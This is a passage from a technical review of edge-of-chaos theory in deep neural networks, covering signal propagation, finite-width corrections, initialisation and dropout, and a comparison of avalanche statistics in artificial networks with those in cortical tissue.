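The distance itself changes by $\sqrt{\chi_1}$ per layer, so the Lyapunov exponent is $\tfrac12 \ln \chi_1$. The network is in the ordered phase, where all inputs converge, if $\chi_1 < 1$, and in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate, if $\chi_1 > 1$. The edge of chaos is the line $\chi_1 = 1$.

Small departures from one add up quickly. After $l$ layers the squared distance has changed by $\chi_1^l = e^{-l/\xi}$, where $\xi = -1/\ln\chi_1$ is a depth scale:

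| χ₁ | Depth scale (layers) | Squared distance after 100 layers, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.000027 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 0.37 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 1.01 | −100.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | −10.5 | 13,800 |

When the depth scale is negative, the distance between two inputs grows with depth until it is no longer small. Every pair of inputs then approaches the same correlation, which is below one. Near the critical line $\chi_1 = 1$, the depth scale is about $1/(1-\chi_1)$, so it diverges with an exponent of one and is analogous to the correlation length in a magnet.

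For tanh, the line starts at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, $\sigma_b^2 = 0$. The weight variance on the line rises to 1.24, 1.47, 1.76 and 1.95 at bias variances of 0.002, 0.013, 0.05 and 0.09. Biases enlarge the signal and push more units into the flat parts of tanh, so staying on the line requires larger weights.

ReLU, the function that passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, has a single critical point rather than a critical line. Its slope is one for half of all Gaussian inputs and zero for the other half, so $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2/2$ whatever the signal size, and criticality requires $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. The signal size then obeys $q^{l+1} = q^l + \sigma_b^2$, which has a fixed point only if $\sigma_b^2 = 0$. The critical point $(\sigma_w^2, \sigma_b^2) = (2, 0)$ is He initialisation, a standard setting in practice.

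### Gradients and the first training experiments

Backpropagation computes gradients from the output back towards the input, multiplying at each layer by the same slopes $\phi'$ and the same weights, transposed. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Information Propagation* that the mean squared gradient also changes by a factor of $\chi_1$ per layer. With $\chi_1 = 0.9$, the gradient 100 layers below the output is about 0.5% of its size at the output, so the early layers hardly learn. With $\chi_1 = 1.1$, it is 117 times as large as at the output. In random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, the measured gradients grew and shrank exponentially as predicted.

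Their derivation treated the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although both passes use the same weights. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, removed this assumption for gradients that start in a random direction. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors, so the growth of these gradients has the same distribution as the growth of small differences between inputs, at any width.

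Schoenholz and colleagues then tested whether the depth scale limits how deep a trainable network can be. They trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with weight variances from 1 to 4 and a bias variance of 0.05. Networks trained when their depth was less than about six depth scales, the depth at which the signal has shrunk by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400. Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for why the limit falls there. It was similar across both data sets, different training times and two training algorithms.

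This was the first quantitative evidence that distance from the edge of chaos matters for training. However, the experiments measured whether networks could fit their training data. The networks that did so reached 98% test accuracy on MNIST but only 55% on CIFAR-10. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) concluded that tuning a deep network to the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best performance on new data.

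### The power law on the line

On the line, $\chi_1 = 1$ and a small distance does not change to first order, so one has to go to the next order. Let $c$ be the correlation between the $z$ values of the two inputs, and $\varepsilon = 1 - c$ their dissimilarity. Once both signals have reached size $q^*$, the correlation in the next layer is

$$F(c) = \frac{1}{q^*}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\right]\right),$$

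where $u$ and $u'$ are Gaussian variables with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c$. Differentiating the average with respect to $c$ replaces both copies of $\phi$ by $\phi'$ and adds a factor of $q^*$. The first derivative at $c = 1$ is therefore $\chi_1$, and the second is $\sigma_w^2 q^*\, \mathbb{E}[\phi''^2]$. Expanding $F$ around $c = 1$ gives

$$\varepsilon_{l+1} = \chi_1 \varepsilon_l - \kappa\, \varepsilon_l^2, \qquad \kappa = \tfrac12 \sigma_w^2 q^*\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi''(\sqrt{q^*}\,\zeta)^2\right].$$

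With $\chi_1 = 1$ and slow change, this becomes $d\varepsilon/dl = -\kappa\varepsilon^2$, with the solution

$$\varepsilon_l = \frac{\varepsilon_0}{1 + \kappa\varepsilon_0 l} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{\kappa l}.$$

The edge of chaos predicts that dissimilarity falls as a power law, in proportion to one over depth. Away from the critical line, it approaches its final value exponentially.

For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, $\kappa$ is about 0.16. Two pairs of inputs that start with dissimilarities of 0.2 and 0.02 reach 0.047 and 0.015 after 100 layers, and 0.00062 and 0.00060 after 10,000 layers. So even on the line, the network gradually loses the information about which pair was more alike. Caesar calls this compression.

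The exponent of one holds for smooth functions. Tamai and colleagues calculated the decay for several of them, both on the line and near it, and the curves collapsed onto one another after rescaling. ReLU has a kink at zero, which changes the exponent. When two inputs are close, a fraction of units proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ receive values on opposite sides of the kink, and each contributes a squared difference proportional to $\varepsilon$. The correction is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. Solving $d\varepsilon/dl = -k\,\varepsilon^{3/2}$ with $k = 2\sqrt2/(3\pi)$ gives

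$$\varepsilon_l \to \frac{9\pi^2}{2\,l^2}.$$

After 100 layers, any two inputs to a ReLU network differ by less than half a percent in correlation.

These relations describe how similarity changes with depth in an untrained network. They do not imply that loss falls as a power of network size or that gradient noise has heavy tails. They also cannot explain heavy-tailed weight spectra, because the weights are Gaussian by construction.

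### Networks of finite width

A real layer multiplies the squared distance by an average over $N$ units, and this average fluctuates from layer to layer. Caesar therefore treats the logarithm of the squared distance as a random walk with one step per layer.

To see why the fluctuations matter, suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average factor is one, so the squared distance averaged over many networks stays constant. But a factor of 1.1 followed by one of 0.9 gives 0.99, so a typical network with 50 of each ends up with 0.61 times its initial squared distance. A few networks with unusually many large factors keep the average constant.

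More generally, if the factor is $\chi_1(1 + e)$, where $e$ has mean zero and variance $v/N$, its logarithm is on average about $\ln\chi_1 - v/2N$. For tanh, there are further contributions of the same order because the signal size fluctuates too, and because the difference between the inputs becomes partly aligned with the signal. Together they give an average step of

$$\ln\chi_1 + \frac{a_1}{N}.$$

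The constant $a_1$ is −1 for a linear network, −2.5 for ReLU and −1.68 for tanh at a bias variance of 0.05. In Caesar's simulations of tanh networks along the infinite-width line, the measured drift was within 2% of the predicted value at widths of 64 and 256.

A typical finite-width network on the infinite-width line is thus slightly ordered. At width 64, it shrinks the squared distance by a factor of 14 over 100 layers. To keep the distance constant, $\chi_1$ has to exceed one by about $1.68/N$. For tanh at this bias variance, that means raising the weight variance by about $8/N$. The formula predicts a shift of 0.12 at width 64, where simulation gives 0.14, and a shift of only 0.008 at width 1,000. The shift is larger near the zero-bias end of the line, where it falls only as $1/\sqrt N$.

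The typical squared gradient can be much smaller than the average. Caesar measured the squared gradient 96 layers below the output in tanh networks of width 64. On the infinite-width line, the median was 0.08 times the value at the output, while the mean was 1.6 times that value. On the corrected line, the median was 0.83 times the value at the output.

This difference also explains a disagreement in earlier work. Calculations had found no shift in the critical point at order $1/N$, while simulations had found the transition at larger weight variances. The simulations followed individual networks, whereas the calculations averaged over networks, and the critical point of the average moves slightly towards smaller weights. The calculations missed this shift because they expanded in the ratio of depth to width. At a fixed depth, a small shift looks like an ordinary correction to the correlations.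 It can be recognised as a shift only when depth is comparable to width, where the expansion breaks down.

Caesar tested the mechanism by replacing the Gaussian weights with random rotations, which preserve lengths exactly and so remove much of the fluctuation. This change does not move the infinite-width line, but it made the measured shift about four times smaller, as the theory predicts. The measured values were 13 to 18% below the theoretical ones, and Caesar did not find out why.

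In networks of finite width, the power law is visible over only a limited range of depths. At a bias variance of 0.05, a pair of inputs with an initial dissimilarity of 0.5 needs about 12 layers before the $1/l$ decay begins. On the infinite-width line, the extra exponential decay of a typical network dominates after roughly $N/1.68$ layers, which is 38 layers at width 64 and 600 at width 1,000. Even at width 1,000, the power law therefore spans less than two factors of ten in depth. On the corrected line the extra decay disappears, but individual networks still vary widely. At width 64, the squared distance after 100 layers typically varies by a factor of about 12 in either direction.

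### Choosing a point on the line

The condition $\chi_1 = 1$ does not determine which point on the line to use. Near the zero-bias end, tanh networks are almost linear, which limits the functions they can represent. Further along, they are more nonlinear, but $\kappa$ is larger, so they compress the differences between inputs faster. This compression may be one reason why *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2026) found that networks on much of the line train poorly, and that susceptibility predicts learning better than distance from the critical point does.

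Caesar estimated how much information about the similarity of two inputs remains at the last layer. This amount stayed constant along the line until $\kappa$ times the depth reached about two, and then fell. Caesar's initialisation rule, Crinit, uses the most nonlinear point within this limit, which has a signal size of 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96. Crinit then applies the finite-width correction to the weight variance and scales the first layer so that the signal starts at its steady size.

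The tests on MNIST used networks of width 64, without skip connections or normalisation, trained for two passes through the data. Each figure is the mean test accuracy of 100 networks, except where noted:

| Function and initialisation | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, weight variance 1 (LeCun's rule) | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, weight variance 2 (He's rule) | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| tanh, infinite-width line | 95.1% | 89.3% |
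| tanh, Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| ReLU, weight variance 2 (He's rule) | 91.0% | 49.1% |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0% | 92.5% (79 networks) |

Leaky ReLU gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zero, and Crinit sets this slope to limit compression. The other 21 of these networks diverged at 96 layers. At a lower learning rate, none diverged and mean accuracy was 91.1%.

The gains at 96 layers are large, but the finite-width correction accounts for very little of them. The networks in the "infinite-width line" row use the same rule without the correction, and their accuracy differs from Crinit's by less than the statistical error. In a further comparison of 1,000 pairs of 32-layer networks, the accuracies were again the same, although the corrected networks needed 4% fewer steps to reach 85% training accuracy. Random rotations with a weight variance of one, a much older method, reached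 94.3% at 96 layers, better than Crinit with Gaussian weights.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Caesar also tuned the learning rate of every rule and the weight variance (or slope) of the standard ones. Crinit beat the standard rules at their usual settings in all 12 comparisons, and it beat the tuned versions in eight and tied in four. When Caesar gave Crinit an ordinary first layer, it won two comparisons, tied nine and lost one. Most of the advantage that remained after tuning came from Crinit's smaller first-layer weights taking larger steps relative to their size.

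The tuning is better evidence for the edge of chaos. The search over weight variances for zero-bias tanh networks did not use the theory, yet it selected 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of 1.31, the value predicted for finite width. The location of the edge seems to matter for plain networks that are deeper than they are wide. But the evidence comes from two small data sets, and a width of 64 is tiny by modern standards.

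### Dropout removes the critical point

To reduce overfitting, dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, usually different units for each input. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that any amount of dropout destroys the critical point. Dropout zeroes different units for two copies of the same input, so their activations differ and a correlation of one is no longer a fixed point. This smooths out the transition between order and chaos, much as an external field smooths out the transition in a magnet.

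Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, calculated how quickly the depth scale becomes finite. Let $h$ be the dissimilarity that dropout creates in one layer between identical signals. On the former critical line, for a smooth function,

$$\varepsilon_{l+1} = \varepsilon_l - \kappa\,\varepsilon_l^2 + h.$$

The fixed point is $\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{h/\kappa}$. Each layer multiplies a small deviation from it by $1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa h}$, so the depth scale is about $1/(2\sqrt{\kappa h})$. For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, dropping 1% of units gives $h \approx 0.009$ and a depth scale of about 13 layers. Six times this is 78 layers, not far from the limit of about 100 that Schoenholz and colleagues observed in networks trained with small amounts of dropout. Quadrupling the dropout rate halves the depth scale. For ReLU, the depth scale falls as $h^{-1/3}$ instead of $h^{-1/2}$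 because the activation function has a kink at zero.

These are also power laws that follow from the critical point, with the dropout rate as the variable. Fernandez Sarmiento checked them by iterating the infinite-width equations, not by measuring them in trained networks. In a 12-layer ReLU network with very light dropout, training moved the correlations further from the predicted values.

### Mixed functions and skip connections

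Other design choices move the critical point or remove the need to tune to it. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, kept the biases at zero and used the mixture of functions as the control parameter. Each unit receives tanh with probability $p$ and otherwise Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. When $\sigma_w^2$ preserves very small signals to first order, a pure tanh network has $q^{l+1} \approx q^l - 2(q^l)^2$, so its signal decays as $1/(2l)$. A pure Swish network amplifies small signals instead. In a wide layer the two effects simply average. Expanding both functions for small signals, the second-order terms cancel when

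$$-2p + \tfrac{3}{16}(1 - p) = 0,$$

or $p = 3/35$, about 9% tanh. At the critical mixture the signal size does not change with depth, a property that otherwise requires a function with a kink, such as ReLU. Lesser and Chowdhury trained such networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found the best test performance near the predicted mixture.

Skip connections have a much larger effect. They add a layer's input to its output, so that $x^{l+1} = x^l + \phi(z^l)$. Yang and Schoenholz (2017) proved in *Mean Field Residual Networks* that correlations in such tanh networks approach their limit as a power of depth, for any positive weight and bias variances.

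A rough argument shows why. Each tanh layer adds numbers between −1 and 1 to a running total whose mean square grows in proportion to depth. Layer $l$ can therefore change the correlation between two inputs only by a fraction of order $1/l$. If the correlation is a distance $\Delta_l$ from its limit, then

$$\Delta_{l+1} = \left(1 - \frac{a}{l}\right)\Delta_l$$

for some constant $a$, and the product of these factors falls as $l^{-a}$. A plain layer replaces the whole signal instead of adding to it, so it removes a fixed fraction of $\Delta$ and the decay is exponential.

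This power law requires no tuning and persists when the weight variance changes, so it would fail the test for a critical point. Yang and Schoenholz still describe these networks as hovering at the edge of chaos. A measured power law in depth is therefore weak evidence of criticality in any network with skip connections.

Gradients no longer vanish in these networks. In the tanh version they still grow towards the input, but only as the exponential of $\sqrt{l}$. Tuning the variances is still useful because the best values depend on depth. Yang and Schoenholz could use the growth of gradients for tanh, and the distance between inputs for ReLU, to predict which settings would do better on the MNIST test set. Their networks had no normalisation or convolutions, so the results may not carry over exactly to the image-recognition networks that made skip connections popular.

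### Normalisation, transformers and the need for tuning

Normalisation layers rescale the signal to a fixed size. Suppose a network without biases rescales the $z$ values of each input to a mean square of one before applying $\phi$. Doubling all the weights then changes nothing, because the rescaling undoes it. The weight variance cancels from the growth factor too, leaving

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi'(\zeta)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(\zeta)^2]}.$$

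For ReLU both averages are one half, so the factor is exactly one and a wide network is critical at any weight variance. For tanh the factor is 1.18, which would multiply a small squared distance by more than ten million over 100 layers if nothing stopped the growth. Normalisation thus removes the weight variance as a control parameter, but whether the network ends up at the critical point depends on the function. (Batch normalisation, which computes the scale from many examples at once, makes inputs affect one another and needs a separate calculation.)

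Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, combine skip connections and normalisation. Many normalise the input to each block and add the block's output to a running total. Each block then contributes a roughly constant amount, so the argument for skip connections suggests that later blocks change the total by smaller and smaller fractions, even if the weight variance is not chosen precisely. This argument is only a heuristic. The theory above does not cover attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text, and Fernandez Sarmiento lists it as an open extension.

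Fernandez Sarmiento's experiments give some indirect evidence about how much transformers depend on careful signal propagation. The theory for plain networks favours concentrating a fixed amount of dropout in a few layers, and a separate argument about regularisation favours the earliest layers. On CIFAR images, concentrating dropout in the earliest layers lowered the final test loss by 18 to 35% in plain networks, but only by 4 to 7% in vision transformers. At each network's best point in training, the reductions were 1.4 to 2.5% across both kinds. With 80,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet, the transformer's gain at its best point was too small to distinguish from zero. Smaller gains in transformers would be expected if they depend less on careful signal propagation. But moving dropout also changes how strongly it regularises the network, so the experiments do not isolate the effect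 of signal propagation.

Skip connections and normalisation let deep networks train over a wide range of weight variances, so modern architectures seem to need much less tuning than the plain networks of 2016. The size of each block's contribution still matters, however, and may need to change with depth. If a power law in such a network persists across that range of variances, initialisation at the edge of chaos is unlikely to be the cause.

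## Avalanches of activity in deep networks

The depth scale describes what happens to a signal on average. At a critical point, individual bursts of activity should also come in all sizes. Neuroscientists had studied such bursts in brain tissue for about two decades before anyone measured them in artificial networks. Researchers working on artificial networks adopted the neuroscientists' methods and encountered the same disputes.

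### Avalanches in cortical tissue

In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz placed slices of rat cortex, some fresh and some matured in culture, on an array of electrodes. *Avalanches in a Stochastic Model of Spiking Neurons* recounts that the slices stayed silent until the experimenters added NMDA, which excites neurons, and a drug that acts on dopamine receptors. The slices then produced bursts of local field potentials, voltages that reflect the combined activity of many nearby neurons. Beggs and Plenz divided time into short bins and defined an avalanche as a run of bins in which at least one electrode was active, with an empty bin on either side. An avalanche's size is the number of voltage deflections, and its duration is the number of bins.

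The avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 3/2. According to *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain*, the exponent for durations appeared to be 2 and the branching parameter about one. A critical branching process has these values. In a branching process, each active unit activates a random number of others in the next step, and the branching parameter $m$ is the average of that number. An avalanche that starts with one unit contains $1/(1-m)$ units on average, which is 10 at $m = 0.9$, 100 at $m = 0.99$ and infinite at $m = 1$.

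Both exponents take only a few lines to derive. Let $Q_t$ be the probability that an avalanche is still going after $t$ steps. When $Q_t$ is small,

$$Q_{t+1} = m\,Q_t - \tfrac{v}{2}\,Q_t^2,$$

where $v$ is the variance of the number of units that one unit activates at the critical point. The dissimilarity of two inputs near the edge of chaos obeys the same equation, with $\chi_1$ in place of $m$. At $m = 1$ the solution approaches $2/(vt)$, so the density of durations falls as $t^{-2}$. For the sizes, imagine uncovering an avalanche one unit at a time. The number of units still waiting to act goes up or down at random, without drift, and the avalanche ends when it reaches zero. Its size therefore has the exponent 3/2 of a random walk's return time.

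*Neuronal avalanche dynamics indicates different universality classes in neuronal cultures* points out that most models of self-organised criticality reduce to a branching process when activity never returns to a site it has already visited. A branching process does not tune itself to the critical point, so measuring its exponents in tissue does not show how the tissue reached that point.

### Crackling noise

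Crackling-noise theory applies the same reasoning to anything that responds to a slow push in sudden jumps, such as an earthquake fault. The relevant example here is Barkhausen noise, the crackle of a magnet whose magnetisation jumps as an external magnetic field slowly changes. The theory's usual symbols for the exponents of size, duration and mean size at a given duration are $\tau_s$, $\tau_d$ and $\gamma$, so the scaling relation derived earlier is $\gamma = (\tau_d - 1)/(\tau_s - 1)$.

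The theory also predicts the course of an average avalanche. If there is no characteristic scale, a long avalanche should look like a stretched copy of a short one. The average activity at step $\ell$ of an avalanche of duration $D$ is then

$$V(\ell, D) = D^{\gamma - 1} f(\ell/D),$$

which adds up to a size proportional to $D^{\gamma}$. Dividing each profile by $D^{\gamma-1}$ and plotting it against $u = \ell/D$ should put all durations on one curve. For a critical branching process, the height grows in proportion to $D$ and the curve is the parabola $u(1-u)$. For a random walk without drift, the height grows as $\sqrt D$ and the curve is the rounder arch $\sqrt{u(1-u)}$.

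*The scale-invariant, temporal profile of neuronal avalanches in relation to cortical γ–oscillations* reports that avalanche profiles kept the same shape across scales in three awake macaques, and that the size exponent was close to 3/2.

### The dispute over brain avalanches

Many of the objections concern choices in the analysis, such as the threshold that Touboul and Destexhe varied. In recordings from electrodes deep in human brains, *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* found that the threshold mattered little but the width of the time bins mattered a lot. Widening the bins more than a hundredfold lowered the fitted exponent from about 3.1 to 1.3, because wide bins merge separate avalanches. An exponent of 3/2 is therefore informative only if the bin width was chosen for an independent reason. The macaque study set the width to the average interval between events,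 about 3.4 milliseconds.

*Scale-free behavioral dynamics directly linked with scale-free cortical dynamics* compared the sizes of events with those expected by chance. It found that a power law spanning one to two orders of magnitude was not significant, although many earlier studies had considered that range adequate.

Electrodes also record only a tiny fraction of the neurons, so an avalanche that continues among unrecorded neurons seems to stop. This might explain why the exponents vary so much. Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg, in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (2023), cite size and duration exponents from 1.5 to about 3, and $\gamma$ between about 1.1 and 1.3, compared with 2 for a branching process. *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models* uses subsampling to defend the critical account. In directed percolation, a standard model of spreading, active sites activate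 their neighbours with some probability, and activity that has died out cannot restart. Sparse sampling of such a model can reproduce the relations measured in brains.

Estimates of the branching parameter $m$ are less affected by sparse sampling if they are based on correlations in time. These correlations fall as $m^k$ over $k$ steps, and missing units lower the whole curve without changing $m$. Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this estimator to artificial networks that read film reviews. Over long intervals the correlations decayed too slowly for a single $m$, so they proposed that each review has its own value. This explanation involves a mixture over a hidden variable, and hidden variables are also the hardest problem for explaining brain activity by criticality.

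According to *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain*, exponents are uninformative about the critical hypothesis unless they satisfy the scaling relation. Earlier models with a slowly changing hidden variable had produced power laws whose exponents did not satisfy it. Morrell and colleagues simulated non-interacting neurons that each responded with different sensitivities to five slowly fluctuating hidden variables. The size exponent was 1.89 and the duration exponent was 2.11, which predicts $\gamma = 1.24$, the same as the measured value. A single hidden variable could be enough, but several worked over a wider range of settings. Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, likewise found that two non-critical systems passed the full set of tests from a study that had found criticality in many kinds of neural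 tissue.

Defenders of criticality point to experiments that disturb the tissue. Klaus and colleagues note that shuffling the recorded activity removes the power law, as do drugs that interfere with communication between neurons. The shuffling result does not establish criticality, because shuffling would also destroy correlations caused by a hidden variable. The drugs are better evidence. Beggs's *A continuous phase transition in neocortical slice networks* reported that departures from the power law varied systematically with a control parameter, and that a critical branching model reproduced this while purely random models did not. Even this result is not decisive, because a drug might also change the input the neurons share.

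### Avalanches across layers

Ghavasieh and colleagues brought crackling-noise analysis to untrained deep networks, with layers taking the place of time steps. They send in a random input of fixed strength and follow the root mean square of the values that the units receive, $\sqrt{q_\ell}$. An avalanche lasts for as long as this strength stays above that of the input, $\sqrt{q_0}$. Its duration $D$ is the number of such layers, and its size is

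$$S = \sqrt{N} \sum_{\ell=1}^{D} \left(\sqrt{q_\ell} - \sqrt{q_0}\right),$$

where $N$ is the width. Unlike the avalanches in cortex, these are not cascades in which some units switch on while others stay silent. All the units are active throughout, and an avalanche is a temporary rise in their overall strength.

The main experiment used tanh networks with 3,000 layers, no biases and widths from 25 to 1,000. Ghavasieh and colleagues redrew the weights after every 5,000 inputs and stopped at about four million avalanches. Sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude and durations over more than two, a wider range than in most brain recordings. Extrapolating to infinite width gave a size exponent of $\tau_s = 1.34$ and a duration exponent of $\tau_d = 1.53$. At width 1,000, a direct fit of size against duration gave $\gamma = 1.53$, and the avalanche shapes aligned best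 at $\gamma = 1.58 \pm 0.11$. The scaling relation predicts 1.59. Experiments on Barkhausen noise have given similar exponents, 1.33 ± 0.05 for size and 1.50 ± 0.07 for duration, so Ghavasieh and colleagues assigned the networks to the Barkhausen universality class.

This evidence meets several of the requirements for a critical point, but it has two weaknesses. The thousands of avalanches from each set of weights are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than four million. Ghavasieh and colleagues also chose the weight variance at each width by scanning for the straightest log-log plots. The straightness of the plots is therefore poor evidence in itself, although the scan did not directly select the values of the exponents.

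### A random walk has the same exponents

A much simpler process predicts these exponents. The inputs in the main experiment were tiny, with a mean square of only $0.01/N$ per unit, and tanh is almost a straight line for such small values. Each layer therefore multiplies $q$ by the weight variance and by an average of $N$ squared Gaussian values. That average has mean one and variance $2/N$, so $\ln q$ changes by about

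$$\ln \sigma_w^2 - \frac{1}{N}$$

per layer, with a random part of standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$. This is a random walk, like the one Caesar used for the distance between two inputs. It has no drift when the weight variance is about $1 + 1/N$.

An avalanche is then an excursion of this walk above its starting point. The duration exponent is 3/2, as for any random walk without drift. An excursion of $D$ steps reaches a height of order $\sqrt D$, so its area grows as $D^{3/2}$, and the scaling relation gives $\tau_s = 4/3$. (The argument treats changes in $\ln q$ and in the strength itself as proportional, which works while they are small. At width 1,000, the strength typically changes by about 22% over 100 layers.)

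Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, makes this comparison and concludes that it explains the tanh results.

| System | $\tau_s$ | $\tau_d$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process | 3/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random walk without drift | 4/3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| tanh networks | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.53 to 1.58 |
| Barkhausen noise, measured | 1.33 ± 0.05 | 1.50 ± 0.07 | – |
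| Neurons with shared hidden variables and no interactions | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.24 |

The weight variances from the scan also fit this explanation. The plots were straightest when the variance exceeded one by 0.03 at width 25, 0.005 at width 100 and 0.001 at width 1,000. The no-drift condition predicts 0.04, 0.01 and 0.001. By looking for straight lines, Ghavasieh and colleagues seem to have found roughly the point where the walk stops drifting.

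The power law still requires a special condition, a walk without drift. If the weight variance is too small by $\delta$, the power law ends after about $4/(N\delta^2)$ layers. At width $N = 1{,}000$, that is 40 layers for an error of 0.01 and 4,000 for an error of 0.001. The measurements therefore support the existence of a boundary between growing and shrinking signals, close to its predicted location.

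They are much weaker evidence of collective behaviour like that of a magnet. Any random walk without drift satisfies the scaling relation and has avalanche shapes that collapse. By the argument above, a purely linear network with the same weights should give the same exponents while the changes are small. The noise that drives the walk comes from averaging over a finite number of units, so it shrinks as layers get wider. Ghavasieh calculates that large fluctuations survive in the infinite-width limit only if the distance from the critical point shrinks faster than $1/N$. Wider networks therefore need finer tuning, which nothing in an untrained network provides.

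### How noise determines the universality class

The difference between the random walk and the branching process lies in how the noise depends on activity. In a branching process with $X$ active units, each unit adds its own independent randomness, so the total noise grows as $\sqrt X$. In a tanh layer, a stronger signal makes every unit's contribution larger, and the noise in $q$ is proportional to $q$ itself. Ghavasieh combines both kinds in one equation for the signal size:

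$$q_{\ell+1} - q_\ell = h + r\,q_\ell - a\,q_\ell^2 + \sqrt{2D_1 q_\ell + 2D_2 q_\ell^2}\;\eta_\ell.$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the critical point, $h$ is a constant push from the biases and from any nonzero output of the activation function at zero, $a$ describes how the function flattens, and $\eta_\ell$ is standard Gaussian noise. The constants, including $D_1$, come from expanding $\phi^2$ around zero. $D_1$ depends on the term linear in $x$, which is zero for tanh. If the $D_1$ term dominates, the avalanches can have branching exponents. If $D_1$ is zero, $\ln q$ follows a random walk.

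Ghavasieh then constructed one activation function for each case and ran the equation behind this theory for 200 million steps at width 1,000. The exponents came out close to 3/2, 2 and 2 for one function and 4/3, 3/2 and 3/2 for the other. However, the function for the branching case has

$$\phi^2(x) \approx 10^{-20} + 10^{-3}x + x^2$$

near zero, which is negative at $x = -0.0005$. The square of a real number cannot be negative, so no network could use this function as written. The simulation confirms that the equation has two universality classes, but not that an engineer can choose between them by changing the activation function.

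Tamai and colleagues found stronger evidence of a second class by changing the architecture. They tracked the dissimilarity $\rho$ between two inputs rather than the strength of one. Once two signals are identical, they stay identical in every later layer, so $\rho = 0$ is an absorbing state, one that a system can enter but not leave. The edge of chaos is therefore an absorbing phase transition, like the point at which an epidemic only just dies out.

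Infinitely wide, fully connected networks belong to the mean-field class, the class of systems in which spatial position plays no role. That class has the diverging depth scale and the one-over-depth decay already derived for the edge of chaos. In the chaotic phase, the final dissimilarity also grows in proportion to the distance from the critical point. For finite widths, Tamai and colleagues used

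$$\frac{d\rho}{dl} = -\frac{\mu}{N}\rho - \kappa\rho^2,$$

with $\mu$ fitted to simulations. The equation predicts that plotting $N\rho$ against $l/N$ should put networks of all widths on one curve, and curves for widths from 50 to 400 did collapse in this way.

In a convolutional network, small filters slide across an image, so each unit depends only on nearby units in the layer below, and differences between two inputs have to spread from place to place. With a finite number of filters per layer, the spreading is also noisy, and the noise appears to grow as $\sqrt\rho$, where $\rho$ is the dissimilarity, as in a branching process. Simulations matched directed percolation. On the critical line, $\rho$ should fall with depth $l$ as $l^{-0.16}$ for one-dimensional inputs and $l^{-0.45}$ for two-dimensional ones. Going a hundred times deeper would reduce the dissimilarity by a factor of only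 2 or 8, compared with 100 in a very wide fully connected network.

This prediction is more distinctive than the random-walk exponents because it depends on the dimension of the input. But the test was not very strict, because Tamai and colleagues took the exponents from the known class instead of fitting them, and chose the critical weight variance that gave the best collapse. The curves for one-dimensional inputs also tilted away from each other, which they attribute to the difficulty of reaching exactly zero dissimilarity.

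*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) uses "universality class" in another sense, for a group of activation functions that behave alike in deep networks. One class contains tanh and other smooth functions that pass through the origin with a nonzero slope. These classes do not specify avalanche exponents. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) notes that even the right definition of universality for random networks is not fully understood.

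### Residual networks

Ghavasieh and colleagues also analysed three untrained versions of ResNet, an image-recognition network with skip connections. Operations such as convolution and normalisation change the signal strength too much for a fixed threshold to work, so the researchers set each layer's threshold at its average signal strength plus zero to three standard deviations. With a million inputs per version, avalanche sizes and durations roughly followed power laws, and the exponents changed little with the threshold. The ratio $(\tau_d - 1)/(\tau_s - 1)$ was about 2, which agrees with a branching process and with mean-field directed percolation.

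These results are less convincing than those for tanh networks. The smallest ResNet has only 60 layers, even if every operation counts as one, so its avalanche durations cannot span two orders of magnitude. The largest avalanches departed from the scaling. Many pairs of exponents also give a ratio of 2, and Ghavasieh and colleagues acknowledge that the power laws are weaker. Yang and Schoenholz proved that some networks with skip connections have power laws in depth without any tuning.

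A better test is to vary a control parameter. Batch normalisation multiplies its output by an adjustable scale, which is usually set to 1 before training. Ghavasieh and colleagues varied this scale and measured avalanche size relative to each network's typical fluctuations. This relative size changed sharply near a scale of 1, where the corresponding susceptibility peaked. They note that networks in earlier training experiments performed well at scales between about 0.1 and 1, and worse above 1. These results suggest a real change of behaviour at the usual setting. But the three ResNets differ in design as well as size, so comparing them cannot establish whether the peak sharpens with size, as it should at a critical point.

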